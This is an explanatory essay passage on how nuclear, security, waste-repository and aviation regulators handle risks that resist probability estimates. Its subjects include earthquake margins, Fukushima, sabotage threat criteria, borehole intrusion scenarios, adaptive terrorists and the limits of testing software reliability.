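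A margin assessment estimates how strong an earthquake the plant can survive. Reviewers first pick an earthquake well above the design level, and for most plants in the central and eastern United States they chose 0.3 g. In EPRI's version, engineers then choose two sets of equipment, either of which could shut the reactor down and keep it cool. They walk through the plant looking for problems such as weak anchor bolts or a wall that could fall on a cabinet. Finally, they calculate each item's capacity as the acceleration at which they are 95 per cent confident that its chance of failing is below 5 per cent. Engineers call this the HCLPF, for "high confidence of low probability of failure", and they take the lowest HCLPF in each set of equipment as the capacity of the whole set. An item's HCLPF corresponds to about a 1 per cent chance of failure overall, so the tank with A = 1.0 g and β =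 0.4 has an HCLPF of about 0.4 g.

A seismic margin assessment doesn't require a hazard curve, so the disagreement between Livermore and EPRI over hazard estimates doesn't affect the result. The method is also good at finding things to fix, such as a loose cabinet that is worth bolting down whatever the earthquake frequency. But it doesn't produce a core damage frequency, so managers can't use it to decide whether to spend the next dollar on earthquakes or fires. A plant with a capacity of 0.3 g on a quiet site gets the same score as a plant with that capacity on a more active site, even though its risk is lower. The reviewers take likelihood into account only when they choose the test earthquake.

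Plants that carried out seismic PRAs reported core damage frequencies from less than 1 in a million to more than 100 in a million per year. At some of them, earthquakes contributed as much to core damage frequency as internal events did, or more. Nobody could count how many US plants this was true of, because those that used the margin method had no frequency to compare.

### Rules that do not depend on the total

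US regulators judged earthquakes by a separate criterion long before anyone wrote a seismic PRA. Every plant has a design basis, a set of prescribed events that its safety equipment must withstand. For existing plants, engineers estimated the largest credible earthquake at the site and designed the equipment to keep working through it. For new plants, they derive the design earthquake from a probabilistic hazard study, usually with a yearly frequency between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

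Defence in depth adds several layers of protection, so that one mistake does not lead to a release. If cooling fails, a containment building surrounds the reactor, and if that leaks, emergency planners are ready to evacuate people. The layers protect against hazards that analysts left out of the PRA as well as those they included. Earthquakes are a difficult case because a single one can damage the pumps, the containment and the evacuation roads at the same time.

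Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC first issued in 1998, explains how plant owners can combine these rules with PRA results when they want to change something at a plant. The change must comply with the regulations, preserve defence in depth, keep adequate safety margins, increase risk only slightly if at all, and come with a plan to monitor its effects. Only the limit on added risk requires a PRA. If the change adds less than 1 in a million per year to the core damage frequency, the owner generally doesn't have to calculate the plant's total frequency. This helps when part of the total is guesswork, but only if the change has little to do with the poorly known hazard, since otherwise the increase is guesswork too.

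Under NUREG-1855, the uncertainty guide by Drouin and colleagues, a plant owner can handle a hazard missing from the PRA by modeling it, screening it out, bounding its risk, or narrowing the proposed change until the hazard is no longer relevant. For instance, a relaxed maintenance schedule could exclude the equipment that the plant relies on after an earthquake. These options allow a decision without a complete estimate of total risk, but they require a lot of trust in whoever decides that a hazard is small enough to leave out.

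### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The reactors that were running shut down, and emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, where the first four reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled most of the generators and electrical equipment, and three cores melted.

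The plant's original design basis was a tsunami of about 3 metres. Its operator, TEPCO, later raised this to about 6 metres, but by then there were reasons to think that was still too low. Geologists had traced sand deposits far inland to a great tsunami in 869. In 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research body said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast. TEPCO's engineers applied this to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumption, asked a civil engineering society to study it further, and built no new defences in the meantime.

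In Japan, risk studies of individual plants concentrated on internal events. TEPCO's engineers had published a probabilistic study of tsunami heights in 2006, but no one had converted its results into a core damage frequency that regulators used. The probabilistic risk assessment behind Fukushima Daiichi's preparations for severe accidents therefore treated the risk from tsunamis as zero. The plant met a separate criterion for tsunamis, but that criterion failed because the prescribed wave was too small and no one was required to examine what a slightly larger one would do.

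A common assessment would have raised that question. Damage from shaking usually increases gradually, whereas a flood does almost nothing until it tops the barrier and can then disable everything behind it. If a wave above ground level was nearly certain to cause core damage, a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year for such waves would by itself have reached the usual international target for core damage frequency at existing plants. The estimate would have been very uncertain, but even a rough one would have shown that the plant's safety depended on how often such waves occur. A common assessment might not have changed the outcome, because the managers who rejected the 15.7-metre wave could also have given it a very low weight in a PRA. Under either arrangement, the plant needed someone with the authority to act on a disputed warning.

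Regulators afterwards strengthened both arrangements. Japan created a new Nuclear Regulation Authority, which in 2013 required all plants, including existing ones, to protect against a tsunami estimated using current science. The NRC told US plants to reassess their earthquake and flood hazards. Its screening analysis for *Issue 199* had already found that the estimated seismic risk at some plants might have increased. Some plants whose reassessed earthquake hazard exceeded what they were designed for had to carry out seismic PRAs.

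The NRC also ordered plants to prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power and of normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. The industry's response, known as FLEX, relies on portable pumps and generators that crews keep in protected storage. Because the requirement is based on what the plant has lost, it also covers causes nobody has thought of, provided they leave the portable equipment and crew intact.

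### A PRA for a whole site

Fukushima also showed that several reactors can fail together, which a PRA of a single reactor cannot represent. In 2011 the NRC began a study of a whole site with two reactors, two connected pools of spent fuel and a store of dry fuel casks. The study modelled the plant as it was in 2012. *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project* (Cooper, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the whole site.

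For one reactor at power, internal events and internal floods cause a release 69 times per million years. Including fires, earthquakes and high winds raises this to 160, so these three hazards contribute more than half of the total. Crediting FLEX and improved pump seals lowers it to 100.

For two reactors, the frequency of core damage at one or both is

site frequency = frequency at unit 1 + frequency at unit 2 − frequency at both together

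If the units were independent, the last term would be tiny. Cooper and colleagues put it at 10 per cent of one unit's frequency, but adding the two units' frequencies still overstates the site's frequency by only about 5 per cent. The overlap is much larger in strong earthquakes. In the four strongest of the eight earthquake bands they modelled, 90 to 100 per cent of one unit's core damage frequency comes from accidents that also involve the other unit. Earthquakes cause 53 per cent of all double accidents, while for high winds the overlap between the units is below 1 per cent. Adding the two units' results would count most of the accidents from strong earthquakes twice and hide the fact that they damage both reactors at once.

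These earthquake results depend heavily on judgement. For the sixth band, 97 per cent of the double-accident frequency comes from combinations in which the team assumed a link between similar components in the two units. The team had little evidence of how strong these links were, so it estimated their strength from the correlations in the single-unit model and the views of the NRC's specialist in seismic PRA.

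The team also examined one scenario in which an earthquake in the sixth band leads to releases from both reactors and the fuel pools. The crew has about 10 hours to restore cooling to the pools and 22 hours for the reactors, and both jobs need the same portable pumps, water tanks and people. The scenario's estimated frequency is 0.03 in a million per year, compared with 2.5 in a million for a release from both reactors in the same band.

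Even this study did not produce a single total. Combining every release from every source required too much computation, and the team thought a total would offer no insight beyond the separate analyses. The study's summary table lists results for one reactor, the pools, two accidents involving both reactors, and the joint scenario. This supports reporting the parts separately, but it is weaker evidence against a common assessment, because the most useful findings came from modelling how the parts interact.

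The risk to the public was low. For a person living within 10 miles, the chance of a fatal cancer from all hazards to one reactor at power was about 6 in 100 million per year, roughly a thirtieth of the level in the NRC's safety goal. A Federal Register notice on the study describes the margin to such health goals as substantial and the margin for core damage frequency as noticeably smaller. The NRC's *Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Project Documentation (Volume 1)* (2026) announced the draft summary that completed the project in May 2026. Two months later, in *Industry Comments on NRC Draft Report*, Anderson (2026) argued on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, that the large margins give no basis for requiring such studies of existing plants. However, the NRC has studied only one site, and earthquake hazard varies a good deal from site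 to site.

### An earthquake chosen for emergency planning

Before a full PRA exists, developers of small reactors need to know how far evacuation planning should extend from the plant. Large US plants have an emergency planning zone (EPZ) with a radius of about 10 miles. Developers of new designs can apply for a smaller zone based on calculated doses, but someone has to decide which earthquake to use in the calculation. NEI's *Selection of a Seismic Scenario for an EPZ Boundary Determination* (2026) is the industry's proposal for making that choice. Its stated aim is to avoid relying too much on the highly uncertain tails of hazard curves.

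The rule uses an earthquake with twice the peak acceleration of the site's design earthquake. This acceleration is capped at 1.0 g if shaking of 1.0 g has a mean frequency below 3 in 100,000 per year. If such shaking is more frequent, the cap is the acceleration with a mean frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year. Analysts assume that every component with at least a 10 per cent chance of failing in that earthquake does fail, in whatever way gives the highest dose. They also assume that operators achieve nothing for 24 hours unless an analysis shows that their chance of error is below 10 per cent. The zone must include everywhere the dose would exceed 1 rem in the 96 hours after the release begins.

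In NEI's example of a small reactor in a 0.5 g earthquake, 36 of 50 component groups fail. The mean dose drops below 1 rem between 25 and 100 metres from the reactor building, though other hazards could require a larger zone.

The factor of two comes from seismic PRAs of existing reactors, whose HCLPF capacities range up to about twice the modern design earthquake for their sites. NEI justifies the 1.0 g cap by arguing that planning in advance for anything stronger would bring little benefit, because at that level regional power would almost certainly be out and roads, bridges and communications would be badly damaged. This argument is sensible for evacuation routes but less convincing as a reason to leave out the radiation dose, because people who cannot leave may need a sheltering plan even more.

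As a check, NEI applied the rule to 11 existing sites. The chosen earthquakes had mean frequencies of about 9 to 28 in a million per year, below the 50 in a million that NRC guidance cites for core melt accidents. NEI then divides these frequencies by ten, arguing that the assumed set of failures has at most a 10 per cent chance of happening in such an earthquake. Its own example does not support this. The eight sturdiest groups on the list of failures each have a 10 per cent chance of failing at 0.3 g. With a typical β of 0.4, each group's chance of failing at 0.5 g is about 50 per cent. If the groups failed independently, the chance of all eight failing would be less than 1 per cent. But one earthquake shakes them all, and if they tend to fail together, that chance could approach 50 per cent.

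The mean frequencies meet the target without the division by ten. At the 95th percentile, two of the sites reach 74 and 87 in a million, and there the conclusion depends on that division. The method therefore avoids much of the uncertainty in the hazard curve but adds uncertainty about how failures are linked, the same uncertainty that Cooper and colleagues had to settle by judgement.

NEI has been discussing the method with the NRC since 2023. It asked the NRC to endorse an earlier version, and the agency replied with *Preliminary Observations, Comments, and Questions on NEI White Paper* (2024). The covering email, *NEI WP on Seismic Scenario for EPZ boundary determination* (Sosa, 2024), pointed out that the paper had left some of the staff's 2023 questions unanswered. They met again in September 2025, and NEI submitted the revised version on 30 January 2026 with *Request for NRC Review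 and Endorsement of NEI White Paper* (Facemire, 2026). In July, NEI asked the NRC to waive its fees for reviewing a broader method for low-frequency earthquakes. That letter, *Fee Exemption Request for NEI 26-03, Revision 0* (Facemire, 2026), describes a "disconnect" between the industry's risk-informed guidance for advanced reactors and traditional seismic design requirements.

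## Why are sabotage and human intrusion often kept out of nuclear risk totals?

Regulators have often kept sabotage out of nuclear risk totals because they concluded that it has no defensible probability. A saboteur chooses when and where to attack, and may choose differently after learning how a plant defends itself. Seismologists, by contrast, disagree about how often strong earthquakes occur but accept that there is a frequency to estimate. Regulators have sometimes also excluded people who might cause harm by accident in the far future, such as a driller who bores into buried nuclear waste without knowing it is there, on the same grounds as sabotage.

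### Sabotage and the NRC's safety goals

In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the NRC wanted analysts to count every kind of initiating event as well as current methods allowed, except sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, because it had no basis for measuring those risks. It called them very low and promised to keep them that way, but it had no figure to support that description. A later paper on updating the policy shows that the NRC still applied the goals to reactor accidents and not to sabotage. The core damage frequencies that plants compare with regulatory limits therefore include nothing for a deliberate attack.

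A citizens' group challenged this position over the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC had declined to assess sabotage in the plant's environmental statement because it said nobody knew how to estimate the risk. The Third Circuit (1989), a federal appeals court, sided with the NRC on sabotage, though it found that the agency had not considered carefully enough some design changes that could limit the harm from severe accidents. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the case, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, the judges thought the NRC had reasonably concluded that existing techniques gave no meaningful basis for measuring the risk of sabotage. They also held that the NRC did not have to analyse a worst case instead.

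Another appeals court took a different view in 2006, in a case about spent-fuel storage at Diablo Canyon in California. It held that the NRC could not refuse to consider the environmental effects of terrorism just because the risk could not be quantified, since the agency could still describe those effects in words. The Third Circuit declined to follow that ruling in 2009.

### The design basis threat

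For security, the NRC uses a separate criterion, the design basis threat, which describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. In the public version, the attackers are well trained and willing to die. They may work in several teams, carry automatic weapons and explosives, use vehicle bombs, attack computers and have help from an insider. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and other details secret. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tests each plant's guards.

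Security planners use much of the logic of a PRA without its frequencies. A fault tree shows which combinations of equipment an attacker would have to disable to damage the core, and planners call each combination a target set. In the earlier power-loss example, destroying both diesel generators does no immediate harm while the plant still has outside power. The outside supply and the two generators together could form a target set, and guards would prevent the accident by saving any one of the three.

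A full estimate of the risk would need three quantities:

risk = frequency of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × harm if it does

A design basis threat analysis assumes an attack and focuses on how likely it is to succeed. Like a seismic margin assessment, it helps managers find a plant's weaknesses but does not let them compare the value of another guard with another fire door.

The prescribed attackers can also be too weak, just as the prescribed tsunami at Fukushima was too small. In February 1993 an intruder drove a station wagon through a gate at Three Mile Island and into the turbine building. Less than three weeks later, terrorists set off a van bomb under the World Trade Center in New York. The NRC added vehicle bombs to the prescribed threat the following year and made the threat more severe after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office,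 which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the NRC had made the later changes. NRC staff had altered parts of their draft after hearing from the industry, which made it appear that the threat was based on what plants thought they could reasonably defend against. A secret criterion is especially open to this suspicion because outsiders cannot check it.

### The Yucca Mountain committee

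A nuclear waste repository has to work for far longer than anyone will be guarding it. In 1992 Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write safety standards for a proposed repository for spent fuel and other highly radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The EPA had to base them on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. Among other questions, Congress asked the Academy whether scientists could predict the probability that people would breach the repository within 10,000 years.

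The National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) concludes that analysts could assess the site's geology over about a million years and put adequate bounds on the probabilities and effects of climate change, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions. Its third chapter, *Assessing Compliance*, adds that established methods should allow analysts to combine all these results into a single estimated risk that excludes human intrusion.

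The committee excluded human intrusion because nobody can predict how often people will drill at the site, or whether they would notice a breach and repair it. It is also impossible to know which minerals will be valuable in thousands of years or how people will look for them, and better surveys of rock from the surface could make exploratory drilling much rarer. The committee also found no scientific basis for predicting how long guards, records or warning markers would keep people away, though it still recommended them for the early years.

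The consequences of an intrusion are easier to calculate than its likelihood. The committee therefore suggested assuming a single borehole through a waste canister and calculating the resulting risk. It recommended that this risk be no greater than the limit for the undisturbed repository, because a good repository should still work after a modest intrusion. The test is demanding in one respect, because the calculated risk is not reduced to reflect the chance that nobody ever drills there.

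Unpredictability alone does not explain why intrusion had to stay out of the total. The committee also thought it impossible to predict where future people will live and what they will eat and drink, yet the main risk estimate depends on both, so it advised the EPA to set those assumptions by policy, using present-day knowledge. The EPA could have set a drilling rate the same way. But analysts can estimate the risk from an undisturbed repository without knowing how often people drill, while they cannot estimate any risk without some assumption about who is exposed.

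The committee wanted the EPA to choose the scenario through public rulemaking and to decide in advance what to exclude from the total. Otherwise the licence applicant would have had to invent and defend a future society, and could have been tempted to leave out whatever made its repository perform badly.

### One borehole through one waste package

The borehole is an example of a stylised scenario, one whose details are fixed by rule because nobody can predict them. The regulations in the eCFR's *Human-Intrusion Standard*, part of the US government's online code, require the Department of Energy to do the following:

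1. Find the earliest time at which a waste package would have degraded so much that drillers could go through it without noticing.
2. Assume that people looking for groundwater then drill one hole, using the methods common in the region today.
3. Send the hole straight through a degraded package and into the uppermost aquifer below. Nobody seals the hole carefully, and natural processes gradually alter it.
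4. Calculate how much radioactive material travels down the hole to the groundwater, ignoring any releases caused by unlikely natural events.
5. Calculate the yearly dose to a hypothetical person whose location and habits give them a high but plausible exposure. It must not exceed 15 millirem in the first 10,000 years or 100 millirem after that.

For comparison, Americans receive an average of about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The NRC's *Human-Intrusion Standard* contains the same dose test. The NRC's *Human intrusion scenario* adds the assumption that no solid particles of waste fall down the hole.

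The EPA's original 2001 rule applied a dose limit only to the first 10,000 years. A court rejected that cut-off because it conflicted with the Academy's advice, and the EPA (2008) then added the 100 millirem limit for the period up to one million years. The same two limits apply to the repository without an intrusion. A public EPA summary lists the borehole separately from the earthquakes, volcanoes, climate change and corrosion that the main assessment must cover.

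The repository passed this test easily. The Department of Energy's 2007 web page *Human Intrusion* puts the earliest unnoticed intrusion at least 30,000 years after disposal and the resulting dose to a person living in the area at about 0.002 millirem, one 50,000th of the later limit. The trade publication NS Energy reported that NRC staff also found that the design met the intrusion standard. By then the department had moved to withdraw its licence application and Congress had stopped funding the review, so the repository never received a licence.

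The separate test is not fully independent of the main assessment, because the date of the intrusion depends on how fast the waste packages corrode. A mistake in the corrosion model would therefore affect both results. If the packages failed much sooner than expected, the imaginary driller would arrive while the waste was more radioactive, and perhaps while the 15 millirem limit still applied.

### Objections to the borehole test

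Some critics of the EPA's proposed scenario thought drilling on the mountain so unlikely that the test was useless, since anyone who wanted water would drill in the neighbouring valleys. Others wanted the scenario to include several boreholes, or people who drilled into the repository on purpose. In *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), the EPA agreed that the site had few resources to attract drillers but said it could not rule out drilling. It kept the single borehole because it saw no good enough reason to depart from the Academy's advice, and it left the NRC free to require more scenarios.

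The Department of Energy's result is a better answer to the demand for more boreholes. If the dose rises in proportion to the number of holes, a hole through every one of the design's roughly 11,000 waste packages would give about 22 millirem a year, still below the later limit. The small number of holes therefore mattered little, provided the model of what happens in each hole was sound.

A more serious omission is the dose to the drillers. The National Research Council had warned that drilling could bring waste to the surface and expose them to high doses. The EPA left this exposure out because it depends on the details of the drilling and is a poor measure of how well the damaged repository contains the rest of its waste. That makes sense for comparing repository designs, but a rule meant to protect public health then excludes the people an intrusion would probably harm most.

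In *Academy Recommendations on the Proposed Yucca Mountain Waste Repository* (1997), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette accepted the committee's conclusion about intrusion but questioned its confidence about natural processes. She pointed out that 14 experts who reviewed the site for the Department of Energy in 1992 had all agreed that forecasts of geological activity and of the value of mineral deposits were poorly suited to quantitative risk assessment. She also asked how anyone could realistically estimate geological and engineering factors if unpredictable social events might influence them.

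Shrader-Frechette allowed that the two groups might be compatible, but she faulted the committee for never discussing the earlier review. The committee does have a reason to treat geological hazards and human intrusion differently, because rocks at the site preserve a record of eruptions and earthquakes over millions of years, while no comparable record shows how societies with advanced technology behave. Her objection still shows that the decision to include or exclude each hazard needs its own justification. Taken to its conclusion, the objection would remove some natural hazards from the total rather than add intrusion to it.

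### Drilling rates at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant

The EPA did include human intrusion in the risk total for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, where the government buries plutonium-contaminated waste from its weapons programme in a deep bed of salt. Hardly any water moves through the salt, and the EPA expected no releases if nobody disturbed the site. But companies frequently drill for oil and gas in the surrounding Delaware Basin, so a total that excluded drilling would have left out almost everything that could go wrong.

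The EPA's rule, reproduced in the Department of Energy's (2014) application to renew the site's certificate, requires analysts to assume that drilling happens at random times and places throughout the 10,000-year regulatory period. They calculate the drilling frequency by counting the deep holes drilled in the basin for each resource over the past 100 years and adding up the rates. For the first application, in 1996, this gave 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre per 10,000 years.

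Analysts then treated drilling as a Poisson process. At the original rate, drilling would hit the waste area about 5.5 times in 10,000 years on average. The chance of no hits was e^(−5.5), or about 0.4 per cent, and the most likely number was five, with a probability of 17 per cent. The analysts used a computer to sample many possible drilling histories and calculate the releases in each. To pass, the site had to have less than a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding a limit on total releases, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that limit.

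This approach covers some of what the Yucca Mountain test leaves out. Waste that a drill brings to the surface counts as a release. The analysts also model combinations of holes, as the Department of Energy's *Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2010) explains. One hole might let pressurised brine from below into the waste, and a later one might let the contaminated brine out, a sequence that a test with a single borehole cannot show.

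The weak point is the drilling rate. The 2010 report lists 52.5 boreholes for the 2004 application and 58.5 for the 2009 application. By 2014 the rate had reached 67.3, which is 44 per cent higher than in 1996 and raises the expected number of hits to about 8. The rate rose because companies had drilled more wells, not because anything had happened to the waste. The rule projects the latest century of drilling records over the next 10,000 years, although the oil and gas will probably run out long before then.

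Other ways of choosing the drilling rate gave lower values. In its general guidance for repositories, the EPA had said analysts need not assume more than 30 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years near sedimentary rock, or more than 3 in other formations. Sandia National Laboratories had also asked teams of experts to imagine future societies and estimate how often those societies would drill at WIPP. The rates inferred from their answers were so low that analysts warned against relying on them in a basin with so much drilling.

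The EPA thus got its probability for WIPP by prescribing how to calculate one. This is consistent with the Yucca Mountain committee's view that science could not supply the figure and that policy would have to fill the gap. For Yucca Mountain, the EPA prescribed the intrusion event rather than its rate. The WIPP rule also excludes deliberate intrusion by treating accidental drilling for resources as the most severe case. Where drilling is the main hazard, engineers using a rate set by convention must at least examine how much waste escapes and by what route. The resulting probabilities are reliable only as estimates of how the repository would perform if people kept drilling as they do now.

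### Attackers who adapt

A driller who does not know about the waste will not respond to its defences, so assuming a fixed rate of intrusion is at least coherent. Terrorists can respond to defences, so assuming a fixed rate of attack can lead to the wrong advice. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment covering 28 disease agents and toxins. Its event tree had 17 steps, including the terrorists' choice of agent and target and whether the attack worked. Experts estimated the branch probabilities, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

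A National Research Council committee reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It found mathematical errors and a model far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected to reporting each agent's share of the risk instead of its absolute size, since readers cannot tell from shares whether the total is large or small. More fundamentally, it objected to assigning fixed probabilities to terrorists' decisions. Terrorists who learn of a vaccine stockpile against one agent can switch to another, whereas strengthening one pump does not make a different pump more likely to fail.

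Suppose terrorists are certain to attack with one of three agents, and the government can stockpile a vaccine that would prevent 90 per cent of the deaths from agent A.

| Agent | Probability of choice | Deaths without the vaccine | Deaths with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 0.3 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| C | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average, fixed probabilities | | 8,500 | 3,100 |
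| Attackers choose the deadliest agent | | 10,000 | 8,000 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine saves 5,400 lives on average. Against attackers who know about the stockpile and want to kill as many people as possible, it saves only 2,000. Adding an equally good vaccine against agent B saves another 2,160 lives with fixed probabilities, but 7,000 against the adaptive attackers, because they have no deadly alternative left. Using fixed probabilities therefore overstates the value of the first vaccine and understates the value of the second.

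The committee wanted DHS to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe defences and pursue their own goals. One way is a decision tree in which the attackers pick the branch that serves them best. Another is an optimisation model. If L(d, a) is the loss when the defender chooses d and the attacker chooses a, the defender looks for

min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ]

In a game-theoretic model, the defender chooses the defence for which the attackers' best reply does the least damage. Some versions add a third stage, in which the defender responds after the attack, for example by distributing drugs. Game theory can also represent attackers whose aim is not simply to maximise the defender's losses.

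These models don't ask experts for a fixed probability of each choice, but they rely on assumptions about what attackers want, know and can do. Real groups often fall well short of the ideal attacker. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to cause mass casualties with biological weapons before it released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. A government that defends only against perfectly informed and skilled attackers may spend too little on preventing the attacks that less capable groups could carry out.

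Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, while accepting that no single method was likely to be enough. Probabilities can represent an analyst's beliefs about what an adversary will do, and probability theory allows them to change when defences change. In the example, experts might assign agents A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 once terrorists know about the first vaccine. Average deaths then come to 5,200, between the two figures in the table. This answers the complaint about fixed probabilities, but experts must make new judgements for every defence the government is considering.

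Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that attackers act on information that defenders may lack, a problem that updating does not remove. Suppose the defenders' experts reasonably give an attack on a certain building a 10 per cent chance of success. Attackers who have recruited one of the building's guards may know that it would almost certainly work. The experts' estimates can be well calibrated across many buildings and still mislead, because attackers will pick the buildings where they know the estimate is too low. Brown and Cox therefore recommended choosing defences that perform acceptably over a range of probabilities.

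The Academies' later advice on nuclear terrorism depended on what the analysis was for. A 2011 report on security at US nuclear weapons sites, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons Complex*, advised against balancing cost and security by quantifying the risk more precisely. It found no comprehensive way to list a creative adversary's strategies or assign probabilities to them, but said structured methods could help managers understand weaknesses. The Academies' 2023 report for the Department of Defense, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism*, favoured using several methods rather than one.

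An Academies committee on the lessons of Fukushima was more willing to try risk assessment for power plants. In 2016 it urged the NRC and the industry to consider a wider range of attack scenarios, including unconventional ones, and to examine how well guards would perform. It also recommended that the NRC sponsor a risk assessment of attacks on spent fuel stores, to test whether the method could improve security at US plants.

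## How do engineers handle failures they cannot put a number on?

Engineers find it about as hard to say how often a design error will cause an accident as how often a saboteur will. Suppose the two diesel generators in the earlier power-loss example have digital controllers that run the same program, and an error in it stops a generator from starting in freezing weather. Both generators will then fail on the first freezing night that the plant needs them. Engineers can count how often relays and pumps have broken, but they can't learn from those counts whether the error exists. Industries that depend on software mostly calculate probabilities for parts that wear out and regulate how people design and check the rest.

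### Random and systematic failures

This split is explicit in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes its definitions. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation. Nobody can predict when a particular part will break, but large numbers of parts break at a predictable rate. Every other failure is systematic. It has a definite cause, such as a mistake in the specification, which can be removed only by changing the design or how people build or operate the system. According to a note in the standard, engineers cannot accurately quantify how often systematic failures happen.

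IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. If someone lifts the cover, a switch cuts the power and applies a brake, which might have to stop the blade within a second. The brake can wear out, which is a random failure. But if the analysts misjudged how quickly an operator can reach the blade, the operator could lose a finger even though the brake worked as specified.

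The standard has four safety integrity levels, and *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* reproduces the target for each:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in a million |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million |
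| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million |

Engineers calculate whether the hardware meets the target. For the software, they follow tables of recommended development and testing techniques, which become more rigorous at higher levels. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, find this odd because the target applies to the whole safety function, including software, yet the standard doesn't require anyone to demonstrate how reliable the software is. Software therefore has a separate criterion, and its contribution to the calculated failure rate is counted as zero.

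### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation regulators make the same split. The US guidance summarised in *AC 25.1309-1* sets two rules for catastrophic failure conditions, which are those that would probably destroy the aircraft. Each must have an average probability below one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause one. The second rule doesn't depend on probability. An earlier version, the Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), tells engineers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. They can use probability only to dismiss combinations of failures.

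Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those accidents. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that tenth. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system that just meets the limit has about a 10 per cent chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They also note that the requirement, as usually quoted, excludes software faults.

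Software has its own standard, DO-178C, with five levels. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives for planning, coding, reviewing and testing. Level D has 26, and level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. At level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program sounds a warning when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, they must show that lowering the wheels alone stops the warning.

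The standard does not assign a failure rate to any of the levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods of predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which made flight-critical digital controls common in airliners, even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

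The level depends on how severe someone judges a failure to be, and that judgement can be wrong. Software on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing's safety assessment rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Two aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. The software met its specification, so checking the code against it more thoroughly would not have helped. A PRA would probably not have helped either if its analysts had made the same assumption about the pilots.

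### Three billion hours of testing

Regulators leave out a failure rate because nobody could test for it. If software fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λn). This drops to 5 per cent when λn is about 3. A test of *n* hours without a failure therefore supports, with 95 per cent confidence, the claim that the rate is below

3 / n per hour.

Ladkin and Littlewood give this rule in tables. For the aviation limit, it means 3 billion hours:

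| Claimed failure rate | Hours without a failure | On one computer | On 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 10 million per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Two papers made this argument in 1993 and looked for ways around it. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. For six experimental programs, they calculated that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years just to find the last bug that had to be fixed before the trend reached the aviation target. Fixing bugs also has diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold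 while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, because the errors that cause frequent failures tend to appear first.

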